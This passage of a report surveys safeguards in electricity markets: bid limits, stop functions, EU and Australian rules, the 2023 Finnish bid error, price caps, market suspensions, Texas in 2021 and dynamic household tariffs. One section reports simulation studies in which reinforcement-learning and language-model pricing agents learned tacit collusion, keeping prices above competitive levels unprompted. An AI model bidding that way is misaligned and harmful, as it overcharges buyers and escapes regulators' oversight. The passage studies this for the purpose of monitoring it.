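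Other limits apply to each order's price, quantity and value. Nord Pool's *Erroneous orders* (2025) gives the example of a trader who types 200 MW for a plant that can produce only 20 MW. If the quantity limit equals the plant's capacity, the software flags the order and the trader has to deal with it before the auction closes. A limit on the number of orders per completed trade can stop two algorithms from endlessly reacting to each other.

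A capacity limit suits a single plant because no correct offer can exceed what the plant can produce. A company that buys and resells power has no physical maximum, so someone has to choose a limit, and one set too low would also block legitimate trades. If the software only asks the trader to confirm an order over the limit instead of blocking it, a hurried trader can confirm a wrong number.

Alarms warn staff if the algorithm exceeds a limit while trading. Staff can then use a stop function, which Nord Pool recommends making accessible remotely and even if the internet connection fails. The company should decide in advance who may use it, because a faulty program will keep trading until someone has permission to stop it. A milder version stops new orders but leaves existing ones in the market.

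Some companies may also want an operator presence check, in which the algorithm regularly sends its supervisor a message and stops unless the supervisor confirms it. In AEMO's 30-minute price review, by contrast, the price stands if the question goes unanswered. The presence check shows only that someone is at the desk, and that person could confirm the message without looking at any bids. Stopping the software also has risks. In Australia the last accepted bid stays in force, so a battery could follow an outdated plan until someone replaces the bid.

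The company also keeps logs that show investigators which version of the algorithm was trading, with which settings, and who approved it. The logs can't stop a bad bid, but without them the company may be unable to tell whether a person or the program caused it.

### What EU law requires

The EU's regulation on wholesale energy market abuse, known as REMIT, gained a section on algorithmic trading in 2024. Under Article 5a, a company that trades by algorithm must have resilient systems and suitable trading limits, and must prevent erroneous orders. It must test and monitor its systems, plan for their failure and keep records for five years. It must also notify its national regulator and ACER. The regulator can ask at any time how the strategies work, what limits apply and how the company tested them.

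The law lets the company set the size of each limit and doesn't require a person to approve a bid. It doesn't specifically require formal approval of a new algorithm either, but Nord Pool recommends it, based on the broader duty to have effective controls.

ACER's guidance on these rules isn't binding. The current edition dates from December 2024, and ACER confirmed in 2026 that it is still valid. The guidance covers any program that reacts to market signals and decides whether to place an order, or decides the order's timing, price or quantity.

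The duties in Article 5a don't apply to a company whose software only points out opportunities to a trader, provided that the trader places the order. This exception assumes that the trader adds a useful check. If a trader copies every recommendation, the market receives the same bids as it would from an automated system, but the company still avoids those duties.

REMIT's ban on market manipulation applies to both. In ACER's view, a mistaken order can be manipulation if it sends a false signal about supply, demand or price, even if nobody intended it. In Nord Pool's example, a company that accidentally offers 500 MW at €250 sells nothing if the market price is €50. But if it offers the same amount at €30 and the price is €40, it sells power it didn't mean to sell and may lower the price. It may then have to publish the mistake before buying the power back, because trading on an undisclosed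 error of that size could be insider trading.

ACER returned to the subject in its August 2026 quarterly report. According to Bulusu (2026), in *ACER highlights ‘balanced approach’ to regulate algo trading in energy markets*, ACER believes the EU should keep the efficiency gains of algorithmic trading while ensuring that enforcement keeps up with the speed and scale of modern markets.

### Who answers for an automated bid in Australia

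Australia's market rules ban false or misleading bids, whether a person or software writes them. A bid breaks the rule if the company doesn't genuinely intend to honour it or has no reasonable basis for making it. A separate rule requires that the plant be able to carry out the bid.

If a battery's software relies on a reading that has stopped updating, it might offer an hour of power when the battery can supply only ten minutes. Even if nobody meant to mislead the market, the company would struggle to show a reasonable basis for the bid if it had never checked the readings. Supervising the software can help the company show that it had a reasonable basis for its bids, and it also helps protect everyone else in the market.

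According to the AER's August 2026 bulletin, a company is responsible for any breach by software that bids in its name, even if it bought the software from a vendor. The vendor can also be liable if it was directly or indirectly involved in the breach. The AER advises companies to vet vendors, check that they can adapt the software to their own plant, and audit it regularly. It also expects them to make sure that a vendor with several clients bids for each one independently.

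The AER expects "appropriate oversight" but does not require anyone to approve each bid. It considers the risk higher when software sends bids straight to AEMO and the company cannot verify or adjust them. A company whose staff could check and change any bid would fall outside that higher-risk description, even if they never looked at one.

Companies must give a reason for each rebid and keep extra records of late ones. For automated rebids, the AER suggests in its bulletin that companies record the program's instructions, what triggered the rebid and at what threshold. It would accept automatic logs that capture the inputs, decision logic and result. The bulletin has no legal force, so these suggestions become binding only if the AER adds them to its rebidding guideline. The AER was due to finish reviewing that guideline by 30 September 2026.

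### Finland's accidental 5,787 MW

On Thursday 23 November 2023, the trading company Kinect Energy meant to buy electricity for the next day in Nord Pool's auction for Finland, but instead offered to sell an average of 5,787 MW in every hour of that day. According to the Council of the European Union's *Nordpool day-ahead market incident on 23 November 2023* (2023), which contains a note from the Finnish government, the offer price was −€500 per MWh, the lowest the auction allowed. At that price, a seller is willing to pay buyers €500 to take each megawatt-hour.

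The offer equalled about half of the generation expected in Finland that day. The country's wind turbines together had produced no more than about 6,000 MW at any time that winter, according to Suomenmaa's *Onko tässä mennyt kilowatit ja megawatit sekaisin?*. The article draws on Kinect's account to the Finnish regulator. A human error had multiplied a wind farm's production forecast by a thousand, and a stand-in trader who didn't know about the error submitted the final bid.

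An industry representative wondered whether someone had mixed up kilowatts and megawatts. That would fit the numbers, since a forecast of about 6 MW would become about 6,000 MW. But the public version of Kinect's account omits exactly how the error arose, on trade secret grounds.

Nothing inside Kinect stopped the bid, and the bid price was within the auction's limits. Nord Pool also had a check that compared orders with those of earlier days. The Norwegian Energy Regulatory Authority's *Request for information* (2023) records that Nord Pool staff had described this check to Nordic and Baltic regulators in June 2023. The check flagged Kinect's bid with a red alarm.

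In *Finland's Black Friday*, a podcast from the energy news service Montel, Nord Pool's chief executive said the alarm worked but the exchange did not notice it in time to keep the bid out of the auction. Staff normally phone a customer whose bid differs greatly from the day before, but this time they didn't, and the bid went through because the default was to accept it. Nord Pool's later guidance describes the check as a best-effort service and warns that an auction may run with an abnormal order if the exchange can't reach the trader.

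The Finnish price averaged −€203 for the day, compared with €35.28 across the Nordic region, according to Bloomberg's *Trader Error Causes Huge Plunge in Finnish Power Prices* (2023). It stayed at −€500 for ten hours. Finland's grid operator, Fingrid, asked for a new calculation, but the exchanges kept the result. A separate dispute arose over whether the exchanges should be able to reopen an auction after an extreme price.

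The low price was also dangerous, because it gave real power stations a reason to shut down and households a reason to use more electricity. Fingrid's *Electricity market disruption over, production and consumption in balance* (2023) calls the situation a threat to the stability of the electricity system. Fingrid asked generators to stay ready, and they did. A Fingrid manager told Montel that consumption in the cheapest hours was still 1,000 to 1,400 MW higher than the day before, and another Montel guest described blown fuses in weak parts of the local grids.

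Kinect then bought back nearly all the power, mostly from generators asking about €70 to €80 per MWh. By a rough calculation, selling about 139,000 MWh at an average of −€203 cost the company €28 million, and replacing that power at €75 would have cost another €10 million. Its reported loss was higher, at around €50 million. Riku Merikoski, an analyst at the energy company Axpo, thought the total cost to all companies was well above 100 million. He also said that a mistaken order to buy would have been worse, because it would have pushed prices up in freezing weather.

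The regulators' inquiry into Nord Pool ended without a sanction. The Norwegian Energy Regulatory Authority's *Conclusion of inquiry following bid error in Finland* (2024) found no breach of the exchange's obligations under the EU's market rules, though the authority asked the exchange to keep strengthening its safeguards. A separate Finnish investigation under REMIT into the bid was still open in October 2024 and doesn't seem to have led to a published sanction since.

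The known causes were mostly human. A person made the original error, another submitted the bid, and the exchange's staff did not act on a correct alarm. A program may have put the wrong forecast into the bid, but no public information suggests that AI or an automatic bidder was responsible.

A person submitted this bid, so a rule requiring a person to submit every bid would not have helped. A firm limit near the wind farm's capacity would have stopped the bid even if nobody noticed the mistake. A second reviewer might also have caught it, and a once-a-day auction leaves time for that review. Article 5a might not apply to the same mistake today, because it isn't algorithmic trading when a trader uses a forecast to place an order.

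### When software learns to keep prices high

Kinect's bid was a hundred times larger than normal, so a simple comparison could detect it. Bids that look normal can also raise prices if competing programs learn not to undercut each other.

Suppose two companies can each supply 600 MW at a cost of $50 per MWh, in a market that needs 600 MW. If they compete hard, the price falls to about $50. If both offer at $90, they can split the sales and each make a profit of $12,000 an hour.

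One company could offer at $89 and sell all 600 MW, making $23,400 in that hour. But if its rival responds by offering at $50 for the next two hours, the first company makes nothing more, when it could have earned $36,000 over the three hours by staying at $90. A program that tries both strategies often enough can learn to stay at $90, without any contact between the companies. Buyers then pay $24,000 an hour too much.

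Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026), in *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, tested whether bidding programs could learn to collude in a simulated electricity market. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and repeats those that earn more. They modelled bidding as a repeated game in which companies see public results but not exactly what their rivals did. In some cases the programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level, with signs of tacit collusion, although nobody had instructed them to collude.

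This was a simulation, and the effect appeared only in some cases, so the result shows that the danger is realistic but not that it already affects real markets. Real markets are also less stable, because new plants open, the weather changes and rivals replace their software.

Such learning may be fast enough for electricity markets. Pricing software in earlier studies often needed hundreds of thousands of training steps, and a market with a new price every five minutes offers only about 105,000 a year. But *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025), a general study of pricing programs, reports a method that learns quickly and keeps adapting as conditions change. Companies can also train a program in a simulator before it makes its first real bid. The study leaves open whether the result counts as collusion, since each program may only be trying to earn the most over time.

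Language models can do something similar in other markets. In 2024, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer reported experiments in which pricing agents built on large language models reached high prices in simulated consumer markets. Small changes in the wording of the agents' instructions affected how high the prices were. An electricity company might therefore tell its bidding software to protect long-term profit, which sounds harmless, and find that the software bids less competitively than expected.

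Approving each bid separately would not catch any of this. A reviewer at one of the two companies would see a $90 offer, well within any sensible price limit, for power that the plant can deliver. The offer is not false, because the company will honour it. The reviewer can't see the rival's bids or what the price would have been with real competition, and has little reason to object to a bid that makes the employer money.

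A market monitor can compare the bids of all companies over months. For a gas plant, it can estimate costs from fuel prices and check whether the gap between bids and costs is growing. It can also look at what happens after a company cuts its price. If rivals repeatedly respond with a short price war before prices return to the old level, that is more suspicious than a high price alone. In Europe, regulators can ask for details of each strategy under Article 5a, and could use these to test how the programs behave together.

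Batteries are harder to monitor because their main cost is losing the chance to sell the same power later. When the battery raised its offer from $90 to $150, its software may have forecast a price of $400 at six o'clock, or it may have learned that holding back power raises the price the company's other plants receive. The bid is the same in both cases, so the monitor would need to see the software's forecast. The Justice and Equity Centre's *Submission in response to the AER's consultation paper* (2026) argues that there is currently no way to tell whether an Australian generator had a legitimate reason for a rebid or only wanted more profit. The consumer group wants the AER to monitor AI bidding for implicit collusion.

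A monitor should also find out which companies use the same vendor, since one program that bids for several competitors could coordinate them more easily than separate programs could. *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (2026) studies such arrangements in electricity markets.

A suspicious bidding pattern may still not be enough to punish anyone, because cartel law generally requires an agreement or some other coordination between companies. In November 2025 a Danish court found that the company Effekthandel and five heat and power plants had unlawfully coordinated their bids in auctions for electricity reserves, which raised prices, according to the Danish Competition and Consumer Authority's *Maritime and Commercial High Court* (2025). Programs that learned separately might leave no evidence of an agreement or other coordination, so a regulator would have difficulty proving a cartel.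 It could still make the market more competitive or require a company to change its software.

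## Price caps, repeated auctions and market suspensions

Limits on bids apply to one company's orders, but electricity markets also have rules that act on the price once it becomes extreme. None of the rules in this table mentions AI, so they would apply equally to a price spike caused by a learning program and one caused by a cold night.

| Rule | Trigger | Who acts | What replaces the normal price |
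|---|---|---|---|
| Reopened auction, Europe (until 2025) | A price at or beyond −€500 or €2,400 per MWh in most participating countries | Traders, who may change their bids | The result of a second auction |
| Movable price limits, Europe | Extreme prices on two days within 30 | Nobody; a formula moves the limit | Nothing, but later prices can go further |
| Administered cap, Australia | A very high total of prices over seven days | Nobody; the cap starts automatically | A price of at most $300 in 2022 |
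| Market suspension, Australia | AEMO can no longer run the market under its rules | AEMO | A published schedule of prices |
| Emergency orders, Texas (2021) | Forced blackouts | The state regulator | The maximum price, $9,000 |
| Emergency pricing program, Texas | 12 hours at the maximum price within 24 hours | Nobody; the lower limit starts automatically | A price of at most $2,000 |

### Europe's reopened auctions

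Most European countries set the next day's electricity prices in a joint auction called the single day-ahead coupling (SDAC). Power exchanges collect bids until noon, and a shared program then calculates all the prices together. Exchanges in 18 countries used to let traders bid again if the program produced an extreme price.

*Second auctions* (2024), a guide from the Austrian exchange EXAA, explains the procedure. If a price reached the trigger, the exchanges reopened their order books for 15 minutes. Traders could change bids only for the affected period, and only in ways that would make the price less extreme. The program then ran again, and the second result stood even if it was just as extreme.

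In December 2022, the exchanges raised the upper trigger from €1,500 to €2,400 because they expected that winter's high prices to make them reopen auctions regularly, according to EXAA's *SDAC News Second Auction Procedure*.

EXAA counts six reopened auctions in 2015 and 2016 and another six in 2022 and 2023. These auctions are an unusually good test of human review because the program calculated prices both before and after people could intervene. Prices got worse in three of the six later auctions and improved negligibly in the other three. Only a minority of traders changed anything, sometimes fewer than 1%.

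These figures cover only six cases, and the exchanges wanted to abolish the procedure when they published them. Still, the low participation is easy to believe, because most traders had presumably meant their original bids, and a company about to sell power at €2,500 had little reason to help lower the price.

The procedure was also a poor way to find mistakes. When traders make a mistake, it is usually in the quantity, and a large market can absorb a wrong quantity without the price reaching the trigger. The Finnish bid error of 2023 pushed the price to −€500, but the Nordic countries had no second auctions.

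The exchanges had to keep more than 30 minutes free every day for an event that happened about three times a year. If the joint calculation misses its final deadline, the national markets "decouple", meaning they set prices without the usual cross-border trade. The planned move from hourly to 15-minute prices would leave even less time.

The exchanges consulted on ending the procedure. Of the ten organisations that replied, five opposed removal, three supported it and two had no clear preference, according to the exchanges' joint body, the NEMO Committee (2024). EXAA had promised in its guide that the exchanges would make no change without clear support from traders and other interested parties. The exchanges went ahead after national regulators approved the removal, and NEMO Committee's *Second Auction decommissioned in SDAC as of 29 January 2025* (2025) announced the end of the procedure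 in 15 countries.

The three Baltic countries were to keep second auctions until 15-minute prices began. *European day-ahead power market rolls out 15-minute trading intervals* (Balkan Green Energy News, 2025) reported that the switch took place on 1 October 2025, so second auctions have ended.

Exchanges now rely on checks for wrong bids instead of extreme prices, as described in NEMO Committee's *Alternatives to SDAC second auction* (2024). Traders use their own tools to check bids before noon, and each exchange compares orders with limits such as the trader's past volumes. If an exchange and a trader identify a significant mistake after the first calculation, the exchange can reject the results, correct or remove that bid, and have the program run again with all other bids unchanged.

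This can fix a costly error that leaves the price looking normal. But somebody has to notice the error within minutes, and in the Finnish case the exchange's staff missed a correct alarm. The exchanges don't publish their exact checks, and they say they won't correct small errors after noon. An extreme price is final if nobody made a mistake.

### A maximum price that rises by formula

The joint auction has a maximum and a minimum price. According to ACER's *Decision No 01/2023* (2023), these are technical limits, and the exchanges must have a mechanism that widens them automatically when the market is likely to reach them. EU law does not allow the limits to work as political price caps.

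Until January 2023, if the price in any one area exceeded 60% of the maximum price for even one hour, the maximum rose by €1,000 across the whole joint auction five weeks later. In the auction of 3 April 2022, French prices for two hours of the next morning reached €2,712.99 and €2,987.78. The maximum was then €3,000, so it rose to €4,000 from 10 May, as SDAC (2022) announced.

On 16 August the price in Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania hit €4,000 for one hour. OKTE's *Harmonised maximum clearing price for SDAC to be set to +5,000 EUR/MWh* (2022), a notice from the Slovak market operator, gave 20 September as the date of the next increase in the price cap.

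The maximum price matters most in a shortage, when some buyers will pay whatever the auction allows. A supplier that needs 1,000 MW for an hour then pays €4 million if the maximum is €4,000/MWh and €5 million if it is €5,000/MWh. Some traders also have to deposit more money as security when the maximum rises.

This time, EU energy ministers intervened, calling on 9 September for an immediate suspension of the automatic increase. Four days later, EPEX SPOT's *No changes in harmonised maximum clearing price for SDAC from 20 September* (2022) announced that the maximum would stay at €4,000. The five-week wait was meant to let companies prepare, but it also gave people time to object. Luxembourg's regulator later told ACER that the formula still required €5,000 and that the procedure did not allow anyone to suspend it.

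ACER worried most about several increases in quick succession. When prices rise, companies may build power stations and factories may use less power, but neither happens in five weeks. If the maximum price keeps rising before anyone can respond, customers pay more for the same amount of electricity and the extra money goes to generators.

The exchanges proposed a much stricter trigger: the price would have to exceed 70% of the maximum for five hours spread over three days. ACER thought this was too strict because prices could repeatedly reach the limit without meeting the test, and investors would have less reason to build. It kept the 70% threshold but required only two pricing periods on two different days within 30 days, and it halved the increase to €500. The new maximum applies after 28 days, and further spikes during that wait do not count.

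ACER's *New automatic maximum price limit adjustment mechanism* (2023) reports that neither of the 2022 events would have changed the maximum price under the new rule. It also tests a harsher case in which prices hit the limit for four hours a day on three consecutive days, every five weeks for 20 weeks. The old rule would have raised the maximum more than ten times, by over €10,000 in total, while the new rule would raise it four times, by €2,000 in total.

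The maximum price can't come down again. The exchanges and the board of national regulators wanted a way to lower it after a calm period, but ACER's director refused because, under EU law, a higher limit applies until a further increase is necessary. If a mistaken bid helped to trigger an increase, the higher maximum would remain even after everyone knew about the mistake.

The trigger has also become easier to meet, although its wording hasn't changed, because it counts pricing periods, which lasted an hour in 2023 and now last 15 minutes. The Greek and Lithuanian regulators had asked ACER to reconsider the test when the shorter periods arrived. But ACER's *Harmonised maximum and minimum clearing prices for single day-ahead coupling* (2026) still requires only two periods, so two quarter-hours can now meet a test that used to require two full hours.

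The exchanges asked for another safeguard that would have ignored prices in areas that traded less than 5 MW, arguing that such a small volume might reflect one trader's mistake. ACER's *Decision No 02/2026* (2026) rejected this because the two-day test already excludes isolated errors and the exchanges had taken the 5 MW figure from a different market.

The formula changed a price limit again in spring 2026, this time the minimum. Prices can fall below zero on sunny or windy days, when solar and wind farms can produce more power than buyers want. In the auctions of 25 and 30 April, prices fell below −€350, which was 70% of the −€500 minimum. SDAC (2026) therefore announced that the minimum would drop to −€600 from 28 May. Nobody had to approve the change, although it increased the maximum loss for a company that mistakenly offered power at the minimum price.

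### How a price cap led to a market suspension in Australia

Australia allows very high prices for short periods but limits how long they can last. AEMO adds up each region's five-minute prices over seven days. In June 2022 the limit on that total, called the cumulative price threshold, was $1,359,100. A region would reach it if its price averaged about $674 for the week, or stayed at the maximum of $15,100 for seven and a half hours. An administered price cap then automatically limited prices in the region to $300.

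That winter, coal plants were out of service and the war in Ukraine had made fuel expensive. On 12 and 13 June the total passed the threshold in Queensland, then in New South Wales, Victoria and South Australia. The cap worked as designed, but the $300 figure dated from 2008. With gas at $40 per gigajoule, a plant that burned 10 gigajoules per megawatt-hour would have fuel costs of $400 for electricity it could sell for at most $300.

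Generators then bid about a quarter of the mainland's generating capacity as unavailable, AEMO's chief executive said. AEMO can order a plant to run, which it calls a direction. It directed five gigawatts on 14 June, according to Utility Magazine's *AEMO announces critical spot market suspension*. Without such measures, AEMO would have had to cut off many customers. AEMO's *June 2022 series of events and reports* says it forecast shortfalls of up to about a third of peak winter demand.

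AEMO had to enter the directions and shortages into its dispatch program as extra constraints, and soon there were too many for the program to satisfy. At times staff had to resolve up to half of the five-minute intervals by hand. AEMO's *Market suspension FAQs June 2022* (2022) explains that the program could still instruct power stations, but that running the market under its normal rules had become practically impossible. On the afternoon of 15 June AEMO suspended the market in every region. Prices came from a published schedule, based on averages from recent weeks, until AEMO lifted the suspension on 24 June.

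A plant that runs under a direction can claim compensation, and several parties, including AEMO, alleged to the AER that generators were withdrawing in order to be directed, according to WattClarity's *AER releases 'June 2022 market events report'* (2022). The AER compelled employees to attend interviews and went through emails and recorded phone calls.

A generator could reach the same decision without a scheme, though. If it stayed in the market at $300, it could ask the AEMC to reimburse its costs, including the profit it gave up by not saving scarce fuel for later. But these claims took a long time. The AEMC counted ten final decisions on them as of September 2024, more than two years after the event. A manager losing $100 on every megawatt-hour in June 2022 could not know how a claim would end.

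The Australian Energy Council's *AEMO Market Suspension Report* says that the market rules failed the industry when it needed them most, and blames a capping regime "conceived for different circumstances". The council represents generators and retailers, which benefit from a higher cap, but the withdrawals did follow the cap, which supports its argument. The AEMC doubled the cap to $600 in December 2022.

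The cap protected buyers from high prices but was too low for some sellers. Anyone who sets a fallback price for an AI system would face the same problem. For example, if Harrow Vale's software froze all prices at last month's level whenever it detected something odd, the company might be unable to buy gas at a cost the frozen prices would cover.

### Texas holds the price at $9,000

In Texas, people set the extreme price. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs most of the state's grid and its wholesale market, and the Public Utility Commission of Texas supervises ERCOT. Early on 15 February 2021, a winter storm shut down so many power plants and gas wells that ERCOT ordered utilities to cut customers off. More than four million homes and businesses lost power.

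ERCOT's pricing program then produced prices as low as about $1,200 per MWh, even though the maximum was $9,000 and the state was severely short of electricity. Customers without power weren't using any, so measured demand fell and the program calculated a lower price.

The commissioners held an emergency meeting that day and ordered ERCOT to count the disconnected customers when it set the price. They reasoned that scarcity is greatest when a grid operator is cutting people off, so the price should also be at its highest. ERCOT raised the price to $9,000. A second order on 16 February withdrew an instruction to correct earlier prices.

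The commissioners also suspended a price limit whose formula would have made prices worse. Texas used this second, lower limit in years when generators had already earned a lot, and set it at $2,000 or 50 times the price of gas, whichever was greater. Fifty times the gas price was normally a few hundred dollars, but during the storm gas sold for hundreds of dollars per unit. At a gas price of $200, the limit would have been $10,000.

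So far, this is a good case for human control. The program could not detect that the blackouts had caused its low price, and the formula could not account for the fuel panic that had made it absurd. The commissioners understood both problems within a day.

ERCOT stopped ordering blackouts just before midnight on 17 February but did not end the intervention, which kept the price at $9,000, until 9:00 on 19 February. Potomac Economics, the Texas market's independent monitor, wrote to the commission on 4 March that holding the price there for those 33 hours was an error. It estimated the extra cost at $16 billion, or nearly $500 million an hour, and recommended recalculating the prices.

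The $16 billion figure applies the price difference to all the power in the market. Many companies both bought and sold electricity or had fixed its price in advance, so a correction would have moved much less money between them. The monitor later estimated that it would have moved billions of dollars, still a large sum for the companies that had been short of power. Brazos Electric, the state's largest power cooperative, had filed for bankruptcy on 1 March with a bill of about $2 billion from ERCOT.

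ERCOT argued that the emergency had not ended when the blackouts did. The grid was still short of reserves, and a price of $9,000 gave generators a strong reason to keep running and big factories a strong reason to stay off. If the price had collapsed at midnight and the factories had all restarted, ERCOT might have had to cut off households again.

The commission's chair, Arthur D'Andrea, gave a different reason for refusing to reprice. Companies had already traded, paid and hedged on the published prices, and he compared undoing that to unscrambling an egg. A correction meant to help consumers might bankrupt someone else, and the commission could not tell whom. The state senate passed a bill to force a correction, but the house did not. D'Andrea resigned that month after a recording emerged of him assuring investors that he would work to keep the prices in place.

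ERCOT's argument justifies a high price after the blackouts, but not necessarily the maximum. The commission's order had tied the $9,000 price to customers losing power, and by 18 February ERCOT was no longer cutting anyone off. The argument about the difficulty of reversing the prices later is stronger, since a retroactive change can punish companies that responded to the original price as intended. That difficulty is also a reason to get the price right at the time, because even an error worth billions may be too complicated to correct two weeks later.

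Luminant, a large generating company, challenged the orders. In March 2023 an appeals court in Austin ruled that the commission had exceeded its powers, because state law leaves prices to competition. The Supreme Court of Texas reversed that decision in June 2024. It held that the law requires competition only as far as is feasible, so the commission was allowed to set the price when the grid was close to collapse. The court did not decide whether the 33 extra hours were sensible.

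Texas therefore doesn't support a simple rule that a person should always be able to take over, because the override also needed a rule for when it would end. If the order had expired when the blackouts stopped, or every six hours unless the commissioners renewed it, someone would have had to justify the $9,000 price again on the morning of 18 February. The commission also judged the complaint about its own order, while Potomac Economics, which was independent, could only recommend a correction.

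The state has since relied more on fixed caps. The commission lowered the maximum price to $5,000, effective January 2022, and stopped tying the lower cap to gas prices. That cap is now $2,000. A 2021 law also required an emergency pricing program. If the price is at the maximum for 12 hours within a 24-hour period, the cap drops to $2,000 without a vote. In February 2021, the price stayed at the maximum for more than three days.

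The Texas cap resembles Australia's and carries the same risk that plants will withdraw if their fuel costs more than they can earn. Texas law lets generators recover reasonable costs above the limit if they can prove them. Australia also offered compensation, so whether plants withdraw may depend largely on whether Texan generators expect to be paid quickly.

### Which prices get a report afterwards

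In Australia, the AER must explain why a price became extreme, which cannot be determined from any of these rules. Until the end of 2025, it reported on every case in which a region's 30-minute price exceeded $5,000.

*Review of Significant Price Reporting Guidelines* (Thorpe and Currie, 2025), a consultants' study for the AER, traces the $5,000 reporting threshold to 2001, when the competition authority allowed the maximum price to rise from $5,000 to $10,000 on condition that someone report on prices above the old limit. The maximum has since roughly doubled, to $20,300 in June 2026, but the reporting threshold has not changed.

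High prices also became more frequent from about 2021, as more supply came to depend on the weather and old coal plants broke down more often. Many of those prices needed no explanation, because a healthy market of this kind will sometimes produce a price of $10,000. A gas plant that runs only a few days a year has to recover its costs on those days. Thorpe and Currie considered a higher threshold but concluded that any fixed number would be arbitrary and could still miss instructive events at lower prices.

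Under its *Significant Price Reporting Guidelines* (2026), the AER instead starts with the highest-priced day of each month and the next highest of the quarter, which makes at least four days a quarter. The AER may choose other days if they seem more significant. *Significant electricity prices April to June 2026* (AER, 2026) calls the old $5,000 threshold "no longer fit for purpose".

That report shows that a fixed threshold can miss a short price spike. On 20 April, the price of a reserve service in Queensland was $15,800 for five minutes. The half-hour average was $2,634, so the old rule would not have required a report. The AER found that a battery at Western Downs was supplying 255.57 MW of energy, but its technical settings allowed it to provide the reserve only when supplying 255 MW or less. Exceeding that limit by 0.57 MW made 122 MW of cheap reserve unavailable. A second battery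 exceeded its own limit by 0.22 MW. The market then needed 23 MW at the high price, and the event added $237,000 to the quarter's costs.

This did not require an absurd bid from any company, and a limit on bid prices or quantities would not have prevented it. Operators can use the finding to change how their software handles the boundary between the two services, and AEMO can watch for the same pattern elsewhere.

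Choosing days by rank also keeps the workload steady. AEMO's fixed trigger for data errors produced thousands of notices when conditions changed in early 2026, whereas ranking selects four days in every quarter. The drawback is that a quarter with 30 extreme days gets the same minimum as one with four, and any extra days depend on the AER choosing to add them.

Thorpe and Currie say one purpose of the reports is to show companies that "we are watching", so that traders think twice before bidding. The reports are less suited to catching software that has learned to keep prices slightly too high, because the days it affects may never be among the highest-priced.

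## Limits on household prices that change automatically

On a dynamic tariff, the customer agrees once to a formula, and ordinary automation then sets each price without human approval. How much an extreme wholesale price can hurt a household depends mainly on how the formula treats such prices.

### One supplier's formula

The British supplier Octopus Energy sells a tariff called Agile, which has a different price for every half-hour. Octopus Energy's *Agile pricing explained* gives this example formula, in pence per kWh before tax:

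price = the smaller of (D × W + P) and 95

W is the wholesale price. D is a multiplier between 2.0 and 2.4, depending on the region, which helps cover the cost of the local wires. P is a premium of 11 to 14 pence that applies only between 4pm and 7pm. The limit of 95 pence keeps the price just under 100 pence once the supplier adds 5% tax. In London, where D is 2.0 and P is 12, the formula works like this:

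| Half-hour | Wholesale price | D × W + P | Household price with tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windy night | −5p | −10p | −10.5p |
| Ordinary afternoon | 9p | 18p | 18.9p |
| Ordinary early evening | 10p | 32p | 33.6p |
| Extreme early evening | 200p | 412p | 99.75p (capped) |

The last row is realistic, since Octopus says its wholesale costs can exceed 200 pence per kWh at peak times. A household that used 1 kWh in that half-hour would pay just under £1 instead of £4.33, and Octopus would lose at least £1.05 before network costs.

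People chose the numbers in the formula, and their choices can affect the price as much as the market does. Sunsave's *Agile Octopus*, a guide from a company that sells solar panels, lists London prices for 15 April 2026 of 31.35p in the half-hour before 7pm and 20.22p in the next. That drop of 11.13p is smaller than the evening premium, which is 12.6p with tax. If D and P were still the same, the wholesale price had risen slightly, and customers saved money by waiting only because Octopus had set the premium to end at 7pm.

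Octopus acknowledges that the formula raises "many subjective questions", such as how to divide fixed costs, and that Agile could lose a lot of money or be excessively profitable. No regulator approves D or P. If Octopus set the London multiplier at 2.2 instead of 2.0, electricity would cost more in every half-hour with a positive price below the cap, but no single price would look wrong.

### What customers get instead of approval

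A household joins Octopus Energy's Agile tariff by accepting the terms in an email. Under the company's *Smart Tariffs* (2023), customers who have signed up or renewed since 11 December 2023 keep the same pricing formula for the length of their contract. Customers who joined earlier agreed that Octopus could change the formula with reasonable notice, so their consent gave them much less certainty about how their prices would be set.

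The cap is the strongest protection because it works even if the customer is asleep. The terms fix it at sign-up but let Octopus Energy change it with notice, and an earlier company post put it at 78 pence. It also limits only the unit price, not the total bill. A home that used 40 kWh a day at the maximum price would owe about £40 a day for as long as the spike lasted.

Octopus Energy usually publishes the next day's prices between 4pm and 10pm and alerts customers to unusually expensive or cheap periods. This gives a household time to move its laundry or charge a car overnight, but it is little use to someone who needs heating at six o'clock. The sales page *Agile Octopus* warns that the tariff suits people who can shift a large part of their use, and at one point it told readers they would probably save more on a standard tariff that winter. Joining requires a compatible smart meter, but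 the listed steps don't include a check on whether the household can shift any of its electricity use.

Customers can also leave Agile at any time without an exit fee, though they can't return to one of Octopus's smart tariffs for 30 days. Leaving helps when prices stay high for months, but not when a spike ends before the switch goes through.

Automatic tariffs also need a default price for days when new data doesn't arrive in time. Octopus's Tracker tariff, which sets one price per day, keeps the last price it received if new data hasn't arrived by 10pm, and Octopus may correct the price afterwards. Reusing yesterday's price is reasonable for household bills because, unlike prices in a five-minute market, household prices aren't needed to keep the grid in balance.

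All of these protections cost the supplier money when wholesale prices rise, so a cap protects households only if the supplier can cover that cost. Nearly 30 British suppliers failed during the energy crisis that began in 2021. Many had promised households prices that they had not secured in the wholesale market, and other customers paid much of the cost. A supplier can reduce this risk by hedging, which means buying power in advance at a known price or paying someone else to bear the cost of a price spike.

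### Griddy in February 2021

The Texas retailer Griddy passed wholesale prices straight to households and charged a fee of $9.99 a month, according to Insurance Journal (2021). It set no price cap of its own. At an average wholesale price of $35 per MWh, energy cost its customers 3.5 cents per kWh before delivery charges, which was often cheaper than a fixed plan. During the winter storm, after the state's regulator ordered the maximum wholesale price, energy cost them $9 per kWh. At that price, a home using 50 kWh a day was charged $450 a day.

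The Texas Tribune (2021) reported that some customers had bills above $15,000. One woman whose bill was normally $200 to $250 was charged about $9,000, according to ABC13's *Texas energy provider sued over electric bills during winter storm* (2021). Griddy charged customers' cards automatically, so some people had paid before they could dispute the charges.

Griddy had warned its customers and urged them to move to another supplier as the storm approached, but many couldn't find one that would take them in time. Although these customers had notice and the right to leave, they could avoid the price only by turning off their heating in freezing weather.

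The state sued Griddy on 1 March. According to State AG Report's *Energy Company Releases Customers from Astronomical Energy Bills*, it accused the company of advertising deceptively by promising wholesale prices that would consistently beat those of traditional suppliers. The state did not argue that Griddy had calculated the prices wrongly. Griddy filed for bankruptcy that month. The final settlement, announced in August, released customers from unpaid charges for 15 to 19 February. Those who had already paid could file a claim against the bankrupt company, but they were worse off than customers who had not paid, because a bankrupt company may not have enough money for everyone.

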